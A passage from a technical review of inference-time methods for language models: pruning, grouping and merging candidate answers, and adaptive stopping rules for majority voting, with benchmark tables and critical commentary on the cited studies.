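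A filter can even lower the share of correct answers while also reducing the number of votes. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model estimated the probability that each of its own answers was true. Overall, 35.4% of the answers were correct, compared with 32.1% of the quarter it rated highest.

### Stopping candidates before they finish

The online version of DeepConf first generates 16 complete candidates and uses their confidence scores to set a threshold. It stops any later candidate as soon as its average confidence over the latest 2,048 tokens falls below that threshold. The strict setting aims to keep the top 10% of candidates, and the lenient one the top 90%.

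With a budget of 512 candidates, the strict setting saved 52% to 57% of the tokens for DeepSeek-8B but only 23% to 31% for Qwen3-32B. If about nine in ten of the later candidates stop early, a 30% saving means they had already written roughly two thirds of their full length. The weak passage often comes late, and judging candidates sooner might not help because the opening is a poor guide to quality. When Fu and colleagues scored finished candidates on only the first 10% of their tokens, the 10% filter lowered average accuracy from the plain vote's 83.0% to 81.9%.

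DeepConf's best-known figure, a saving of up to 84.7% of generated tokens, combines discarding candidates early with ending all sampling once one answer has 95% of the vote weight. For DeepSeek-8B on AIME 2024, discarding candidates alone saved 57%, and both measures together saved 78%. In the lenient setting, discarding candidates alone saved only about 3% for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024 and 10% for GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT 2025.

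Liang and colleagues retested DeepConf's strict setting with 64 candidates and compared it with Slim-SC, which stops candidates that resemble others, and with their own method, STEP. STEP trains a small network to score each reasoning step from the model's internal activations, and weights the final vote by those scores. The table shows their results relative to a plain vote over 64 candidates, averaged over 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

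| Method | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConf, strict | +0.3 | 41% | 10% |
| Slim-SC | −0.6 | 17% | 18% |
| STEP | +1.8 | 29% | 40% |

DeepConf's accuracy rose in seven combinations and fell in eight, even though the filter left only about six votes. It saved the most tokens but the least time, partly because it has to finish its first 16 candidates before it can start the rest.

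Long candidates also fill the processor's memory with key-value states, so some must pause until others finish. For DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025, a plain vote involved 1,526 seconds of waiting for memory and 1,256 seconds of generating text. STEP removes the waiting by discarding the lowest-scoring candidate whenever memory is full.

STEP's accuracy gain seems to come from its scores rather than from discarding candidates early. When Liang and colleagues let all 64 candidates finish and used the scores only to weight their votes, accuracy was equal to or slightly higher than with discarding in all six comparisons. On HMMT 2025 with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy was 65.0% for the plain vote, 71.7% with weighting alone, and 70.0% with both weighting and discarding. Discarding candidates did save time and tokens.

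Park and colleagues avoid part of that problem by never discarding a finished answer. Their system starts 32 candidates and pauses at fixed token counts. At each pause, it saves the answers of finished candidates and stops the unfinished ones that use words such as "Wait" and "perhaps" most often. The final vote includes the saved answers. This vote and a vote over all 32 candidates were both right or both wrong in 3,580 of 3,600 combinations of model and problem, and the system used 28.8% less computation. Most of the problems were easy, but the two methods also scored the same on the two AIME sets, at 75.0%.

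Saving finished answers may matter more than the choice of warning words. Stopping candidates at random lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 93.9% when the system could also discard finished ones, but matched the full vote when the system saved them. Stopping some candidates hurt slightly in a pool of eight, made little difference in a pool of about 16 and helped slightly in larger pools.

### Removing candidates that resemble others

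*Slim-SC* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) treats similar candidates as redundant. It splits each candidate's reasoning into "thoughts" at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". A separate model converts each thought into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If two candidates contain thoughts with a cosine similarity above 0.95 or 0.98 (1 is the maximum), the system stops one of them, chosen either at random or because its own thoughts are more repetitive. It stops no candidates during the first minute, because most begin by restating the problem.

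With 64 candidates from a 14-billion-parameter model, Slim-SC saved 21% to 34% of the tokens on GPQA and AIME 2024, and accuracy stayed within half a point of the plain vote. With QwQ-32B, Hong and colleagues used only 16 candidates on GPQA and eight on AIME. Slim-SC saved less, 1% to 20% of the tokens, and accuracy on GPQA fell by 1.0 to 2.2 points.

The method relies on wrong candidates resembling one another more than correct ones do. Among very similar pairs from the smaller model on GPQA, both candidates were wrong in 45%, both were right in 30%, and one was right in 25%. Stopping a random member of each pair would therefore remove a correct candidate 42.5% of the time. About 58% of the whole pool was correct, so these cuts should raise the share of correct candidates. When the candidate to stop was chosen at random, that share rose only from 57.8% to 59.9%.

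Later tests found larger losses. Park and colleagues found that, with 32 candidates, Slim-SC lowered average accuracy on AIME 2025 from 69.4% to 61.7% across six models. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 63.3%. Liang and colleagues found a loss of at most 1.7 points on AIME 2025, but up to 4.0 on GPQA. Slim-SC seems to have cut much more in Park and colleagues' test, where it removed two thirds of the attention computation on AIME 2025, than in Liang and colleagues' test, where it removed 10% to 34% of the tokens.

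Removing duplicates can damage a vote because the vote depends on how often each answer is repeated. If a system kept exactly one candidate for each answer, every answer would have one vote. Even partial removal favours the runner-up. Suppose 14 candidates give the correct answer and ten give the same wrong one. The correct group contains 91 possible pairs and the wrong group 45, so if every pair with the same answer is equally likely to look alike, the first cuts remove correct candidates about twice as often as wrong ones. After 12 cuts, the expected count is roughly 6.5 to 5.5, which reduces the lead from four votes to one. Slim-SC avoids this only if wrong candidates are similar enough to one another to offset the larger number of correct pairs.

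### Predicting which candidates will agree

In *DeepPrune*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2025) also look for redundancy, but they use the number of similar candidates as evidence. They found that more than 80% of pairs of responses to the same problem ended in the same answer. Embeddings of the first 700 tokens were poor predictors of which pairs would agree, with an AUROC of 0.58 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict from the openings of two candidates whether their answers would match. They report its AUROC as 0.87 in their detailed results but 0.71 in their abstract.

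DeepPrune uses these predictions to sort the unfinished candidates into at most 16 groups. The size of each group is an early count of the votes for its predicted answer. DeepPrune then completes up to 20 candidates from the largest group and takes a vote among them, in case their answers differ. If every group has only one member, it treats the predictions as failed and completes 32 random candidates instead.

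Finishing several members of the group matters. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, voting within the largest group gave the right answer on 90% of the problems, while a set of one candidate from each group would have contained a correct answer on only 70%.

The table compares DeepPrune with a plain vote over 512 candidates. The last column shows how many complete responses would fit in the same number of tokens.

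| Model and benchmark | Vote over 512 (%) | DeepPrune (%) | Tokens saved | Equivalent responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 88.3% | 59 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 91.6% | 43 |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 66.2 | 63.1 | 76.7% | 119 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 86.4% | 69 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 91.4% | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 79.6% | 105 |
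| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 82.2% | 93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA | 70.7 | 68.7 | 52.5% | 245 |

The differences on AIME range from zero to three problems out of 30, in both directions. Accuracy on GPQA, which has 198 questions, fell by 2 to 3 points for both models tested. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that running the extra model adds to the cost.

The savings look large partly because most questions need fewer than 512 votes. A plain vote over 43 to 245 responses would have used the same number of tokens, and on many questions it would have returned the same answer as a vote over 512. Without a comparison to that smaller vote, the results do not show whether predicting agreement works better than sampling fewer responses from the start.

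## Experiments that group or merge candidates before the final step

A system can also reduce the number of candidates without judging any of them bad. *Grouping* puts equivalent candidates together and keeps one from each group. *Merging* combines several candidates into a new object, such as a diagram or a paragraph, that may differ from all of them.

A plurality vote already groups candidates by counting identical final answers together. Matching identical answers rarely works for programs and prose, where two correct responses almost never match word for word. For example, one program may add the numbers from 1 to n with a loop, and another may use the formula n(n + 1)/2. A vote that compares their text would count them as different answers.

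### Grouping programs by what they do

When run on n = 1, 2 and 10, both programs return 1, 3 and 55, so a system can put them in the same group. A faulty loop that stops one number early returns 0, 1 and 45 and goes into another group. The test inputs should be valid, because an input that the problem never allows can separate two correct programs. For n = −3, for example, a typical loop returns 0 and the formula returns 3.

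*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes DeepMind's AlphaCode system, which generated up to a million programs for each programming-contest problem but could submit only ten. It first ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded the roughly 99% that failed. A separate model then wrote new test inputs, and the system grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on those inputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group.

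If 2% of the programs that pass the example tests are correct, ten random picks have an 18% chance of including a correct one. If the correct programs form one of the ten largest groups, picking one program from each of those groups is certain to include a correct one.

The table shows the percentage of validation problems solved within ten submissions, for models with 1 billion and 41 billion parameters.

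| Programs per problem | 1B, filtered | 1B, filtered and grouped | 41B, filtered | 41B, filtered and grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 16.9 | 21.0 |
| 10,000 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 100,000 | 21.5 | 24.1 | 28.2 | 31.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 24.2 | 28.4 | 31.8 | 34.2 |

For the small model, grouping made no difference at 1,000 programs but added 4.2 points at a million. On average, only about six of every 1,000 programs passed the example tests, so at 1,000 the system could usually submit all that passed. At a million, about 5,900 passed, so it mattered which ones the system submitted. The large model's gains show no such trend, and on a separate set of test problems they were only 0.8 to 2.2 points.

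In these figures, a problem counts as solved if any of the ten submissions is correct, so they don't measure delivered accuracy as defined earlier. A product that returns a single program would score lower.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor to AlphaCode that used the Gemini Pro model and added a scorer. After filtering, an average of 50,000 programs per problem remained. The system grouped these programs and kept the ten largest groups, and the scorer chose the best program from each. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 contest problems, compared with 25% for AlphaCode. It needed about 100 programs per problem to match AlphaCode's results with a million. The better model may account for most of the improvement, since Google DeepMind did not test the grouping and the scorer separately.

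### Finding the best groups

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) tackled the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for high-school students. Its six problems are worth 100 points each and consist of 39 smaller subtasks. Contestants may submit at most 50 programs per problem. The researchers' method, GenCluster, used the open model GPT-OSS-120B and worked as follows:

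1. Generate 5,000 programs for each subtask and discard those that do not compile.
2. Have the model write 100 programs that produce test inputs and 100 that check whether an input is valid. Keep an input if at least 75% of the checkers accept it, and continue until there are 100 inputs.
3. Run every candidate on these inputs and group the candidates whose outputs are all identical. Discard any group that returns nothing for some input.
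4. Choose the program with the longest reasoning as each group's representative. Have the model compare each representative with those of ten random other groups, and rank the groups by their wins.
5. Submit programs from the top-ranked groups in turn, starting with the hardest subtask of each problem and moving on once a subtask is solved.

The score rose from 332 points with 50 programs per subtask to 447 with 5,000. The higher score, which comes from a single run, was enough for a gold medal, since the best silver medallist scored 437. The score without a submission limit rose faster. The larger pools contained more good programs, but the system could not find all of them.

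The next table compares ways of choosing the submissions from the same 5,000 programs per subtask.

| Method | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning, no groups | 277 |
| Random programs, no groups | 300 |
| Largest groups first | 300 |
| Groups whose outputs are most common on each test | 314 |
| Tournament, random representatives | 406 |
| Tournament, longest-reasoning representatives | 447 |

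Random choice from 5,000 programs scored lower than GenCluster did with only 50. Ranking groups by size was no better than random choice. AlphaCode had succeeded with the largest groups, but it measured group size only among programs that had already passed the example tests, whereas GenCluster's groups could include any program that compiled and returned an output. IOI problems are also very hard for the model, and when correct programs are rare, the largest groups are likely to share a mistake. Group size, like a vote, is therefore useful when correct behaviour is among the most common.

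Group size may still carry information despite the tie. A random draw of programs already favours large groups, because a group with a tenth of the programs receives a tenth of the draws. Choosing groups at random regardless of size would be a better baseline.

The tournament added about 100 points even with random representatives. Choosing the program with the longest reasoning as the representative added another 40, but choosing by length across the whole pool gave the worst score in the table. Longer reasoning may indicate careful work among programs that behave alike, but may indicate confusion among programs that behave differently. All of these comparisons used one contest, so small differences could be due to chance.

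With more test inputs, good and bad programs were less often in the same group, but there were more and smaller groups, which made ranking harder. Increasing comparisons per group from one to ten helped, and further comparisons added little. The best program was in one of the top 50 groups for 35 of the 39 subtasks. But the 50 submissions have to cover all of a problem's subtasks, with an average of about eight submissions per subtask, so a good program in the fortieth group may never be submitted.

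Generating the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, and the tournament used about as many. Using the tournament's tokens to double the number of programs instead would probably have improved the score less. The tournament raised the score by 133 points over the best ranking without one, while each doubling of the pool between 50 and 5,000 programs added only about 17 points, even with the tournament.

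Stronger models may need smaller pools and less elaborate selection. Samadi and colleagues recount that OpenAI's specialised o1-ioi model reached gold-medal level at the 2024 contest by generating up to 10,000 programs per problem and grouping them to make its selection. OpenAI's later o3 model reached the same level with about 1,000 programs and a simpler procedure.

### Grouping prose by meaning

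Slim-SC compares responses by their embeddings, an approach that can also be applied to essays, which can't be run on test inputs. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) use a method they call semantic cluster voting, which groups responses with similar embeddings and returns the most central member of the largest group. They tested the method on three open models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 1 to 64 responses per question, and had GPT-4o mini score the prose answers from 1 to 10.

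With Qwen2.5-3B, the main model tested, voting over 32 responses raised accuracy on 200 mathematics problems from 59% to 67.5%. On 120 open-ended requests, such as brainstorming and creative writing, 64 responses improved the average score by 0.24 points (95% interval 0.05 to 0.44), and fewer responses gave no clear improvement. Universal self-consistency improved the score by 0.33 points with eight responses but had no measurable effect with 64. On questions with a definite answer that takes a sentence or more to state, neither method clearly beat a single response, however many responses were sampled.

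Grouping did not improve scores on the open-ended requests. Returning the most central of all 64 responses, without forming groups, scored 7.93, compared with 7.91 for semantic cluster voting. The responses were so alike that the largest group typically contained 97% of them. For example, when asked "Should I buy a horse?", the model began all 64 responses the same way and varied only the factors it listed.

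Ahmed and Elafifi link this sameness to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Without that training, the largest group typically held only 38% of the model's responses. The comparison with the tuned model's 97% is rough, because that figure probably comes from the larger pool. They report both figures for eight responses per request, but eight responses cannot produce a median of 97%. The untuned model also wrote much worse answers, and voting over them did not make up the difference.

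Raising the temperature to 1.5 made the responses more varied but lowered the average score of a single response by 0.81 points. Voting recovered only 0.17 of that, so the result was still worse than one response at the normal temperature.

The researchers conclude that the responses limit the gain, rather than the method of choosing among them. Their evidence supports this for methods based on agreement. But responses with the same meaning can differ in quality, and the judge scored only the responses that some method had selected. The experiment therefore does not show how good the best of the 64 was, or how much a good scorer could have improved the result by selecting it.

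Another remedy is to plan different approaches before generating the candidates. In *Advancing the Pareto Frontier of Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Path Plan Aggregation*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2025) trained a planner to write several short plans in one call, so that each plan could build on or differ from the earlier ones. The original model then followed each plan separately, and a trained scorer chose among the solutions. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics and science benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model, with the same scorer in every row.

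| Candidates | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Three without plans | 49.4 |
| Three that follow the same plan | 54.2 |
| Three with plans written separately | 54.2 |
| Three with plans written together | 58.4 |
| Eight without plans | 57.0 |

Writing the plans separately was no better than using one plan three times. Writing them together added about four points, so three candidates matched or slightly exceeded eight unplanned ones with roughly half the output tokens. The scorer's results warrant some caution. On the difficult science questions of GPQA, it raised accuracy from 34.8%, for a vote over the same eight unplanned candidates, to 69.4%. That is surprisingly high for a model of this size choosing among its own answers, and close to the 70.7% that GPT-OSS-20B reached with 512 votes in the pruning experiments above.

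### Merging answers with a fixed structure

Merging is easiest when an answer consists of parts that a program can match and count. *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) merges candidate graphs, which consist of labelled items and the connections between them. Its method, AbsCon, matches items across candidates by meaning and by position in the graph. It then records the share P of candidates that contain each item and connection. The result is a *partial model*, which holds every possible part with its value of P.

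A constraint solver chooses which parts to keep. It maximises

Σ [x × ln P + (1 − x) × ln(1 − P)]

where x is 1 for a part that it keeps and 0 for one that it drops, subject to the rules for a valid graph. Without any rules, the best choice is to keep every part that appears in more than half of the candidates, which amounts to a separate majority vote on each part.

The rules matter most when the candidates disagree. Suppose the task is to arrange animals in a hierarchy, and of ten candidates, four place "dolphin" under "whale", three under "mammal" and three under "fish". No placement has a majority, so voting on each placement separately would drop all three and leave the dolphin unconnected. But a valid hierarchy gives every item except the top one exactly one parent, so the solver has to keep one placement. It keeps "whale", which has the most votes, unless that breaks another rule.

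The following results are averages across four models (two versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1), with ten candidates per question. F1 combines the share of returned connections that are correct with the share of correct connections that are returned.

| Method | Flowcharts (F1) | Hierarchies (F1) | Small programs (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 77.7 | 65.0 | 51.8 |
| Separate vote on each connection | 76.0 | 56.5 | 37.3 |
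| Vote on the results of valid programs | – | – | 76.7 |
| AbsCon | 78.5 | 73.6 | 78.8 |

Separate votes did worse than a single response on all three tasks because they dropped too many correct connections or produced programs that could not run. Merging with rules helped most on the hierarchies. On the small programs, which answer questions about a scene, simply discarding candidates that failed to run and voting on the remaining results produced 25 points of AbsCon's 27-point gain. Merging is therefore hard to justify there unless few candidates run successfully.

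Chen and colleagues also varied the number of candidates from 1 to 20 for the two Llama models. Quality levelled off at about five candidates for the 8-billion-parameter model and at five to eight for the 70-billion-parameter model. It then declined slightly for the smaller model on hierarchies and programs. The researchers suspect that small models repeat common mistakes, which become more dominant as candidates are added. With five candidates from the smaller model, AbsCon gave more correct answers on the programs than always picking the best candidate would have, because it could combine correct parts of different candidates.

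### Merging prose

Prose has no fixed parts to count, so most systems have a language model write the merged version. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023), an early design, ranked the candidates first to keep poor ones out of the merged version. It collected one response from each of 11 open models and used a small ranking model to compare them in pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to merge responses, then combined the top three.

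ChatGPT then ranked the results against the 11 original responses on 5,000 requests. The best single model had an average rank of 3.90, the top-ranked candidate 3.20 and the combined response 3.01 (lower is better). Ranking alone accounted for about four fifths of the improvement. The rest may not come entirely from combining, because the researchers trained the writer to reproduce reference answers that mostly came from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which could have taught it a style that ChatGPT preferred. They always combined three responses, so the experiment does not show whether two or six would have worked better.

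*Don't Rank, Combine! Combining Machine Translation Hypotheses Using Quality Estimation* (2024) merged candidate translations using a model that estimates quality without a reference translation. Merging scored higher than choosing one candidate at every pool size from 5 to 200. With 5, 10 and 25 candidates, it matched the score from always choosing the best candidate. Translations of the same sentence present ideas in the same order, which probably makes them easier to merge than essays.

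For longer answers, researchers can measure what merging preserves. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), a judge checked three candidate answers to each of 100 research tasks, and then the merged answers, against the same list of criteria. The table shows the percentage of criteria that the final answer met under direct fusion, in which a model simply combines the three answers, and under a multi-stage procedure called a council. The second column is calculated for comparison.

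| Candidates that met the criterion | One candidate chosen at random | Direct fusion | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| One | 33.3 | 43.7 | 51.1 |
| Two | 66.7 | 79.6 | 85.7 |
| Three | 100 | 97.4 | 99.1 |

Direct fusion lost more than half of the good points that only one candidate had made, although it kept about ten percentage points more of them than a random choice would. It therefore behaved partly like a vote, favouring points that several candidates made. It also almost never met a criterion that all three candidates had missed. Passing on more candidates makes more good points available, but many of the additional ones may appear in only one candidate and be lost.

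Overall, the council scored 71.0, direct fusion 69.1 and a single answer from Claude 70.5. Combining three answers was little or no better than asking one strong model, though both methods scored far above a single answer from Grok, which scored 50.2.

Merging can also carry over unwanted features of the candidates. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting language models for national use, uses merging prompts that instruct the model to answer the user directly, because otherwise phrases such as "combining the best of both responses" appear in the result. The prompts also instruct it to follow only the format the user requested, since it would otherwise copy the candidates' formatting. The system shuffles the candidates before the model reads them. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) includes a separate step in which a model corrects incoherent passages in the combined text and removes repetition.

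### Summarising candidates in stages

*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) notes that long prompts remain a bottleneck even when a model has learned to aggregate. Several methods therefore shorten the candidates before combining them. They aim to pass on information from the whole pool in compact form, whereas recursive aggregation gives each call a small group of whole solutions.

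*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) introduces Parallel-Distill-Refine. In each round, the model writes several drafts and condenses them into one summary of limited length. The summary records where the drafts agree and contradict one another, which facts are established and what remains unsolved. The system then discards the drafts and starts the next round from the summary. It can also pass on the best k drafts unchanged, which preserves their details but takes more space.

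*PaCoRe* (2026) instead condenses each response into its own short message. Every response in the next round starts from the original problem and all the messages. This keeps the lines of reasoning separate, but the prompt still grows with the number of responses. If 32 responses of 20,000 tokens each become messages of 500 tokens, the prompt shrinks from 640,000 tokens to 16,000. With 320 responses, the messages would take up 160,000 tokens, while a shared summary limited to 2,000 tokens would not grow.

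Shorter prompts do not necessarily lower the total cost. Suppose an output token again costs as much as five input tokens, and a separate call reads each of the 32 responses, 20,000 tokens long, to write a 500-token message. Writing the messages then costs as much as 32 × (20,000 + 2,500) = 720,000 input tokens, more than the 640,000 needed to read all the responses once in full. Condensing saves money when several calls use the messages. If the next round generates four new responses, reading everything in full for each one costs 2,560,000 input tokens without prompt caching, compared with the equivalent of 784,000 for writing the messages and reading them four times.

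Charts for such methods can also understate the cost of a large number of drafts. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* separates the total number of tokens from the number on the path to the final answer, which it uses as a measure of waiting time. With 16 drafts of 8,000 tokens each, a 1,000-token summary and an 8,000-token final answer, that path contains 17,000 tokens, but the user pays for 137,000.

Condensing can also remove the detail needed to settle a disagreement. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with long agent runs, using summaries cost far more than using only the final answers and gave slightly worse results.

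## Experiments that stop sampling once the answer is settled

With a fixed N, every question gets the same number of responses, although some questions need far fewer than others. In the log that Komiyama and colleagues released, GPT-OSS-20B answered each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems 85 times. On 13 problems, more than 90% of the answers were correct, so a few votes would settle the result. On another 14, the correct answer had a smaller lead, with only 20% of the votes in one case, so a reliable result could take dozens of votes or more. On the remaining three, the most common answer was wrong, so more votes could not help.

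Adaptive stopping saves responses on the easy problems by ending the sampling once one answer has a clear enough lead.

### Stopping on a clear lead

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, the best-known early method. After each response, it compares the votes for the leading answer, v₁, with those for the runner-up, v₂. It assumes that every split between these two answers was equally likely at the start. The probability that the model really does give the leader more often than the runner-up then follows from a beta distribution, and equals the chance that v₁ + v₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most v₁ heads. Sampling stops when this probability exceeds 95% or when it reaches a limit, which is 40 responses on most tasks.

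The table follows one run in which the third response disagrees with the rest.

| Responses | Votes for A and B | Probability that A is more common (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–0 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 2–0 | 87.5 |
| 3 | 2–1 | 68.8 |
| 4 | 3–1 | 81.3 |
| 5 | 4–1 | 89.1 |
| 6 | 5–1 | 93.8 |
| 7 | 6–1 | 96.5 (stop) |

Without the disagreement, the run would have stopped after four responses, the minimum under this rule. A variant based on the Dirichlet distribution compares the most common answer with all the others at once. It gave similar accuracy but took about 100 milliseconds per check instead of 0.03. Both times are negligible compared with the time a model takes to write a response.

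Across 17 reasoning and programming benchmarks and three models, Adaptive-Consistency used 3.3 times fewer responses on average than voting over a fixed number of responses, and lost less than 0.1 points of accuracy. Its best-known figure, 7.9 times fewer, comes from one true-or-false task. The reported ratios seem to be averages over tasks, which overstates the reduction in total responses. On mathematics, the reported ratio is 3.3, but the average number of responses fell from 40 to 13.8, a factor of 2.9.

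The 95% threshold does not guarantee that the rule finds the model's most common answer 95% of the time, because each check is another chance to stop too soon. Suppose two answers have true shares of 55% and 45%. The first four responses all give the less common answer in 4.1% of runs, and it takes a 6–1 lead in another 1.8%. By the seventh response, the rule has stopped and chosen the less common answer in 5.9% of runs, and later checks increase that share.

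### Stopping after a unanimous batch

In *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024), Li, Yuan and colleagues proposed early-stopping self-consistency, which samples responses in small batches and stops when all the answers in a batch agree. If no batch is unanimous, it takes a vote over all the responses. The researchers used batches of eight, up to 64 responses, on MATH and batches of five, up to 40 responses, on other tasks. The last column of the table shows results for a vote over a fixed number of responses that matches the early-stopping average. Accuracy is in percent.

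| Model and benchmark | Average responses | Full vote | Early stopping | Fixed vote, same average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 8.0 of 40 | 89.29 | 89.29 | 89.07 |
| GPT-4, MATH | 42.4 of 64 | 60.32 | 60.32 | 59.98 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 14.7 of 40 | 85.69 | 85.67 | 84.82 |
| GPT-3.5, MATH | 52.4 of 64 | 49.97 | 49.96 | 49.79 |
| Llama-2 7B, GSM8K | 31.2 of 40 | 21.75 | 21.74 | 21.52 |
| Llama-2 7B, MATH | 62.5 of 64 | 7.68 | 7.68 | 7.68 |

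Early stopping reproduced the full vote almost exactly, but it saved few samples when the model's answers seldom agreed. As the last column shows, a smaller fixed N would have kept most of the accuracy, because the voting curve was already nearly flat. Adapting N to each question added less than one point of accuracy in these six cases.

Li and colleagues estimate that a batch of eight leads to an answer other than the most common one at most 0.2% of the time. Their calculation uses a normal approximation and considers only one batch. Without the approximation, an answer with just under half the probability fills a batch of eight 0.4% of the time. If two answers are nearly equally likely, the total risk over eight batches is about 3%.

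### Approaching the result of infinitely many votes

*Best-of-∞*, which Komiyama and colleagues first released in September 2025, takes the result of infinitely many votes as its target. Its stopping rule uses a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the votes fit the hypothesis that the leading answer is the modal one than the hypothesis that it is not. The approximate formula is

BF = s × P / (1 − P)

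where s is the number of different answers so far and P is the estimated probability that the leader is the modal answer. The system stops when BF reaches a chosen threshold, or at a maximum number of responses.

P has to allow for answers that have not yet appeared. The method assumes that after n responses, the next one contains a new answer with probability α/(n + α). With the researchers' choice of α = 0.3, this is 9% after three responses and 3% after ten. To estimate P, the program draws 1,000 possible sets of answer probabilities that fit the votes, with one extra entry for all unseen answers, and counts how often the leader has the highest probability.

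By this formula, one, two, three and four identical answers give Bayes factors of about 14, 37, 89 and 204, while a 3–1 split gives only about 8. A threshold of 100 therefore requires about four identical answers, much like the Beta rule. The factor s makes the rule more lenient when answers are scattered. A threshold of 100 requires P to be 98% if two different answers have appeared, but only 91% if ten have.

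Komiyama and colleagues tested thresholds from 2 upwards with at most 100 responses per question. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of three responses matched the accuracy of a fixed vote over 10, and an average of about 10 matched a fixed vote over 100. The rule saved a smaller share of tokens than of responses, because it stops early mainly on easy problems, where responses are short. In the tests that included the Beta rule, the new rule did at least as well with the same average number of responses, and in several cases did better.

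#### Weighted mixtures of models

The same approach extends to several models. For each response, the system picks a model at random according to fixed weights. With infinitely many votes, a question is solved if the weighted share of the correct answer exceeds that of every wrong one. These conditions are linear in the weights, so the weights that solve a given question form a flat-sided region. An optimisation program searches for the set of weights that lies inside the most regions. If many sets tie, the researchers choose one far from the edges, where correct answers lead by more and fewer votes are enough.

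On AIME 2025, the limit was 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B and 83.3% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, while a mixture with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 reached 93.3%. The mixture's gain over GPT-OSS-20B came from one problem, whose correct answer was 240. GPT-OSS-20B gave that answer only 16% of the time and gave 188 more often. Phi-4-reasoning gave 240 in 30% of its responses, enough to make it the most common answer in the mixture.

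Choosing weights on the test problems makes mixtures look better than they would on new problems. When the researchers chose weights on AIME 2024 and tested them on AIME 2025, 106 of 165 three-model mixtures matched or beat the best single model in them.

### Learning from earlier questions

The Beta rule starts each question with no idea how concentrated the answers will be, although a model's record on similar questions offers a clue. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, use that record. The simplest case has two possible answers and a known share p for the more common one, without knowing which answer it is. To be right with probability 1 − δ, the system stops when the lead reaches

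ln[(1 − δ)/δ] / ln[p/(1 − p)]

rounded up. For 95% confidence, a lead of three votes is enough if p = 0.8, and a lead of eight if p = 0.6, regardless of how many votes it took to build.

The exact calculation soon becomes too slow as the number of distinct answers grows. Huang and colleagues prove that, if the shares are known, tracking only the top two counts and the total is as efficient as the exact calculation in the limit of very high confidence. They simulated a case where the top two answers had shares of 0.5 and 0.2. With a target of 95%, this rule found the modal answer 96.4% of the time, using 12.4 responses on average, while the Beta rule found it 99.5% of the time but used 24.6. With a target of 70%, the Beta rule stopped after one response and was right only half the time.

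In practice, the shares for a new question are unknown, so the researchers learned typical patterns from 70% of a benchmark's questions and tested the rule on the rest. On CommonsenseQA, with a 95% target, the rule stopped after one response for both Qwen-2.5-72B and GPT-4o mini, because single responses already matched the modal answer about 95% to 97% of the time on average. Such a target is an average over questions, so a system can meet it without ever voting on the hard questions where voting would matter most.

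### Tests that remain valid whenever sampling stops

A stricter kind of test limits the error rate on each question, no matter how often the system checks the votes. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one answer, chosen in advance, is the model's single most common answer. A system could choose that answer from a few preliminary responses and then test it on fresh ones.

The test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit and repeatedly stakes a fraction λ of their current wealth on the chosen answer against a rival. Each vote for the chosen answer multiplies that wealth by 1 + λ, and each vote for the rival multiplies it by 1 − λ. If the chosen answer is no more common than the rival, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 60 is at most 1 in 60. With λ = 0.5, a 14–2 lead gives 1.5¹⁴ × 0.5² = 73, which is enough to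 pass. The Beta rule would stop at 8–2. CITE averages over several values of λ because the best one depends on how common each answer is, which is unknown.

A common rival may not have appeared yet, so CITE also calculates an upper limit on the share of any unseen answer. This limit is about 35% after 12 responses and 7% after 100. CITE certifies the chosen answer only when a lower limit on that answer's share exceeds this upper limit. For a total error rate of 5%, each of the three parts (the bets and the two limits) may fail 1.67% of the time, which is why the bets must reach 60.

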